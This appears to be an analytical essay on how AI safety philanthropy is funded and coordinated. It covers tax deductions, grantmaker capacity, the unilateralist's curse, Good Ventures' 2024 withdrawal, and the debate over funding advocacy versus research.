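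*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates what losing the tax deduction costs a donor. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) can deduct all but the first $25,000. At a 35% rate, the deduction saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), where each dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to make up the difference.

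Most private foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching programmes give little or nothing to 501(c)(4)s, because of legal restrictions or paperwork. They therefore have little or no money to withdraw when an individual supports one, so φ is close to 0 for them. But their wealth doesn't help a 501(c)(4) lobbying group either. Work that only a few donors can fund can stay short of money in a rich field even if nobody is free-riding.

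The source of money also affects how much people trust the work. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, has noted that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. If Good Ventures cuts its grant to a reviewer because Anthropic employees have given more, the reviewer ends up with the same budget but is less independent of Anthropic.

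Good Ventures' founders also have an interest in Anthropic. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake, worth about $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle early that year. Tuna said they did this partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

Donors can avoid some of these problems by staying anonymous. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI regulation, had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to political committees. Hiding the source makes one donor's money as usable as another's, but it is awkward for Public First Action, which lists transparency as its top policy issue.

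Advisers can also treat donors' money as interchangeable when the donors don't. Berger wrote in his 2025 review that donors' dollars "are not fungible" and that Open Philanthropy did not yet have clear principles for handling this, beyond being open with donors about the risk.

### Grantmakers who are too busy to react

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said limited staff time was the main thing preventing it from doing more. In mid-2026, Manifund counted 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient and two at the OpenAI Foundation. Based on this year's expected giving, that is about $14 million per person at Coefficient and $125 million per person at the foundation. A team of two has little time to find out which of its grantees have received gifts from other donors.

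Funders who ignore each other will generally give more in total than funders who respond to each other. If A and B never look at what the other gives, each acts as if it were alone and puts half of its $10 million into the shared work. The total is $10 million, which matches the joint optimum exactly only because of the logarithms. For a project with a fixed funding gap, ignoring each other is wasteful, because both may pay for it.

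A gift can also save a foundation's time. Suppose a grantmaker needs two weeks to assess a request, whether it is for $200,000 or $2 million. If a donor funds the $200,000 project, the grantmaker can skip it and use the two weeks to assess and approve a $2 million grant that would otherwise have waited. The foundation has withdrawn the whole $200,000, so φ is 1, but the gift has released ten times as much money for another project.

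Staff shortages contributed to the best documented case of underfunding in the field. In his 2025 review, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 but had moved too slowly. It had struggled to hire qualified senior people, had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and had not seen soon enough that better AI models were making such research more productive.

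None of these reasons involves waiting for someone else to pay. According to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's technical giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, after it published a detailed call for proposals and changed how it approved the grants. A rise that fast suggests good projects had already been available to fund, though some became possible only because AI models had improved.

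### When separate decisions produce too much funding

More money doesn't help if the project does harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse cases where several people, all wanting only the common good, can each start a project on their own. The person who overestimates its value the most decides for everyone, a problem they call the *unilateralist's curse*.

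In their model, a project has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N funders makes its own estimate, which is V plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and pays for the project if the estimate is above zero. For a harmful project, the chance that at least one funder pays is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(−V) is the chance that a single funder's error is too small to make the project look good. If V is −1, F(1) is 0.84.

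| Number of funders | Chance that somebody funds a project worth −1 |
|---|---|
| **1** | 16% |
| **2** | 29% |
| **4** | 50% |
| **13** | 89% |

With thirteen funders, a clearly harmful project would nearly always find a backer. Suppose a campaign for AI regulation is so aggressive that it would turn one political party against the whole subject. The campaign would go ahead if a single funder backed it, even if the other twelve saw the danger and refused.

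Funders can correct for this without talking to each other if each asks what the project is probably worth given that nobody else wants to fund it. If good and bad projects are equally common, and their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two funders should pay only when its estimate is above 0.54. With four funders, the threshold is 1. At that threshold, the chance that any of them funds a project worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 is still funded 94% of the time.

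Voting works better still. If five funders assess the project separately and follow the majority, they fund a project worth −1 only 3% of the time, compared with 58% if each acts alone. If all five rely on one adviser, the chance is 16%. So funders gain most by forming their own opinions and then deciding together. Sharing an adviser saves them work, but any mistake the adviser makes affects all five.

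Bostrom and colleagues discuss the objection that mavericks have often been right. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons.

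In AI safety, the objection is strongest for research, where a bad grant usually just wastes money. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became MATS, now one of the main training programmes for safety researchers. The programme was then a side project of people connected with a student initiative at Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows. Requiring several funders to agree on a grant like that would protect nobody, and might have stopped it.

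### What close coordination costs

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a project needs every funder's support. If four funders must all agree, a project worth +1 goes unfunded 50% of the time, because one of them is likely to underestimate it. In AI safety, a single refusal can stop a project when the refusing funder supplies half the money, or when the others take the refusal as a sign that the project is bad.

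In his discussion with Moskovitz, Habryka said he had been building Lightspeed Grants partly to help new funders give money away. He said he stopped largely because Open Philanthropy cut its support for everything his organisation did except the website LessWrong. He had also felt discouraged from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is Habryka's account, but Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more diverse funding and was sorry if Open Philanthropy's staff had dissuaded him.

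#### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

The discussion took place in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, in which Open Philanthropy announced in June 2024 that Good Ventures would stop funding several areas and, by default, would not enter new ones soon. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and included research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

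Moskovitz said that the energy and attention each area took, and the criticism it brought, mattered more than the money. He wanted to take on these burdens for causes he felt surer about. He hoped that other funders would take over the areas he left and that a wider group would share the burdens.

This harm to funders can cause under-provision even when a project needs little money. Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth 3 to each of two funders, but whoever funds it also draws criticism equivalent to a loss of 2.5. Neither will fund it alone, because the combined loss of 3.5 exceeds the benefit of 3. If they split the cost and the criticism also divides evenly, each loses 1.75 and gains 3, so both come out ahead. An anonymous co-funder would not help, because it would share the cost but none of the criticism.

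Habryka thought the new policy worked more like a blacklist of methods and associations than a decision to fund fewer priorities. He worried that people would avoid conclusions that might lose them their funding. After hearing his account, Moskovitz accepted that the decisions had created a chilling effect, said he hadn't intended it and promised to try to reduce it.

Good Ventures partly reversed the policy in October 2025. It became open to funding work on digital minds and to considering more right-of-centre AI policy groups case by case. A project that lost its funding in 2024 might not have survived the 16 months before the reversal.

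A large funder can also influence grantees without meaning to punish anyone. Berger warned his staff against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

#### Shared mistakes and shared losses

Funders who rely on the same analysis miss the same things. In a 2025 review, Berger acknowledged that for several years nobody at Open Philanthropy had clear responsibility for information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, although the organisation had recognised early that this mattered. A donor who followed Open Philanthropy's advice closely would probably have neglected information security too.

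Future donors may share a different gap in what they fund. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, quotes a prediction that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, may therefore receive little of Anthropic's money.

The funders' wealth also rises and falls together. Suppose each of two funders has a 20% chance of losing half its money in a given year. If their losses are unrelated, the chance that both lose half in the same year is 4%. If both hold shares in AI companies, the chance is close to 20%. When both lose money at once, neither can make up for the other's lost funding, however well they cooperate.

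Moskovitz wrote that when the cryptocurrency company FTX began giving money, it felt as if the field was getting several large donors, and that he became fixated on the problem once FTX was gone. Unlike FTX, Anthropic has a real business, but its value could fall far below the $1.5 trillion at which it listed. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities are preparing but not counting on an immediate windfall.

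### What the evidence of underfunding shows

People who call AI safety underfunded may mean any of three things. Total funding may be low compared with the size of the risk. Funders may be free-riding, so that all of them would gain from an agreement to give more. Or the money may be going to the wrong projects, which is misallocation and can happen at any level of funding.

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times larger than AI safety philanthropy. It compared climate giving of $9–15 billion in 2023 with its own estimate of AI safety giving in 2024, which must have been roughly $450–750 million. If AI safety receives roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, as Manifund's figures suggest, and climate giving hasn't changed, climate philanthropy is now about 5 to 8 times larger.

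The comparison is only weak evidence that total funding is too low, because it doesn't measure how much good the next dollar would do in each field. That depends on how many good projects are waiting and how much governments and companies already spend. The comparison is no evidence of free-riding, because a stable climate is also a public good, and it has far more funders who could each rely on the others to pay.

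Coefficient's estimate that outside donors could find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones is better evidence, because it is about the next dollar. But free-riding wouldn't produce such a gap. In the equilibrium of the public-good game, each funder judges that its last dollar does as much good in the shared work as in its own cause. A free-riding funder ignores the benefit to others, so by its own standards it isn't passing up better grants.

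The gap instead suggests that something keeps Good Ventures' money from reaching the best projects, such as its own decision not to fund them or their need for a different kind of donor. Funders could close a gap like this without giving more in total. Suppose they spend $300 million on projects that Good Ventures supports and $20 million on ones that it doesn't, and that the next dollar does three times as much good in the second group. If the value of the next dollar in each group is inversely proportional to the group's funding, moving about $33 million to the second group, or about a tenth of the total, would make the next dollar equally valuable in both.

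The estimate is also more than a year old. Coefficient has since nearly tripled its spending, which should have lowered the value of its marginal dollar and widened the gap. But other donors may have funded some of the best opportunities, and improvements in AI may have created new uses for Good Ventures' money.

A sign of free-riding would be funders who give more on condition that others do too. Tallinn made a conditional pledge of this kind to Lightcone Commons, and the first round grew well beyond what Habryka had expected. That growth could mean that funders had been holding back, or that they moved money from other AI safety grants into a convenient new round. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which.

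### Research and advocacy

The most active dispute about misallocated funding in 2026 is over advocacy, meaning attempts to persuade politicians and the public to act on AI risk. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that advocacy has very little money while research has plenty. In 2025, MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI raised more than $30 million from several funders. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 on lobbying that year, while 11 large technology companies spent over $105 million.

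The comparison exaggerates the gap, since technology companies also lobby about taxes, competition law and other matters. OpenAI spent $2.99 million on lobbying. The post also reports that a search of 158 Coefficient grants for the word "policy" found only three policy grants. A commenter quickly named five more above $1 million, though the post's author replied that the recipients seemed to be 501(c)(3) organisations, which can do little lobbying.

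*And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025), by a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, estimates that advocacy receives less than 3% of AI safety funding. The center held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years before it ran out of money and closed. The former employee blames funders for setting too high a bar, but also blames the center for hiring too quickly and losing two members of its founding team early.

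Funders gave two reasons for caution about advocacy. Congressional staff have little time for AI, so a weak group may use up attention that a better one needs. Advocacy can also backfire by making AI safety a partisan issue or by locking in bad rules. Berger has wondered whether safety advocates overstepped in 2024, and noted that the original version of a California safety bill seems to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents.

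Political money has grown quickly since then. Early in 2026, Public First Action's only known large gift was $20 million from Anthropic. In September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the group's fundraising at $80 million. Leading the Future, which backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, had $125 million. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) also reported a large inflow.

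This weakens the claim that advocacy is underfunded, at least for elections. But half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, which has commercial interests in how governments regulate AI. Its new Public Benefit Fund won't add to the total, because the company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* (2026). Money for election campaigns does little to help a small group that explains catastrophic risks to congressional staff.

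Some advisers think individual donors should also give to politicians and political committees. In a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in October 2025 that some of these gifts seemed five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. He gave no calculation, and a year of heavy spending may have used up the best of these opportunities.

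A donor who pays for what the large funders won't fund is in the position that Bostrom and colleagues warn about, so it matters why the others refused. Suppose a campaign is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and funders' errors are the same as before. A donor who judges it worthwhile should think there is an 84% chance that it is good. If two other funders assessed it independently and turned it down, the chance falls to 16%. If they turned it down only because they can't legally pay for lobbying, it stays at 84%. The donor has to ask them which it was, because funders do most of their reasoning in private, as a commenter on the 2026 post pointed out.
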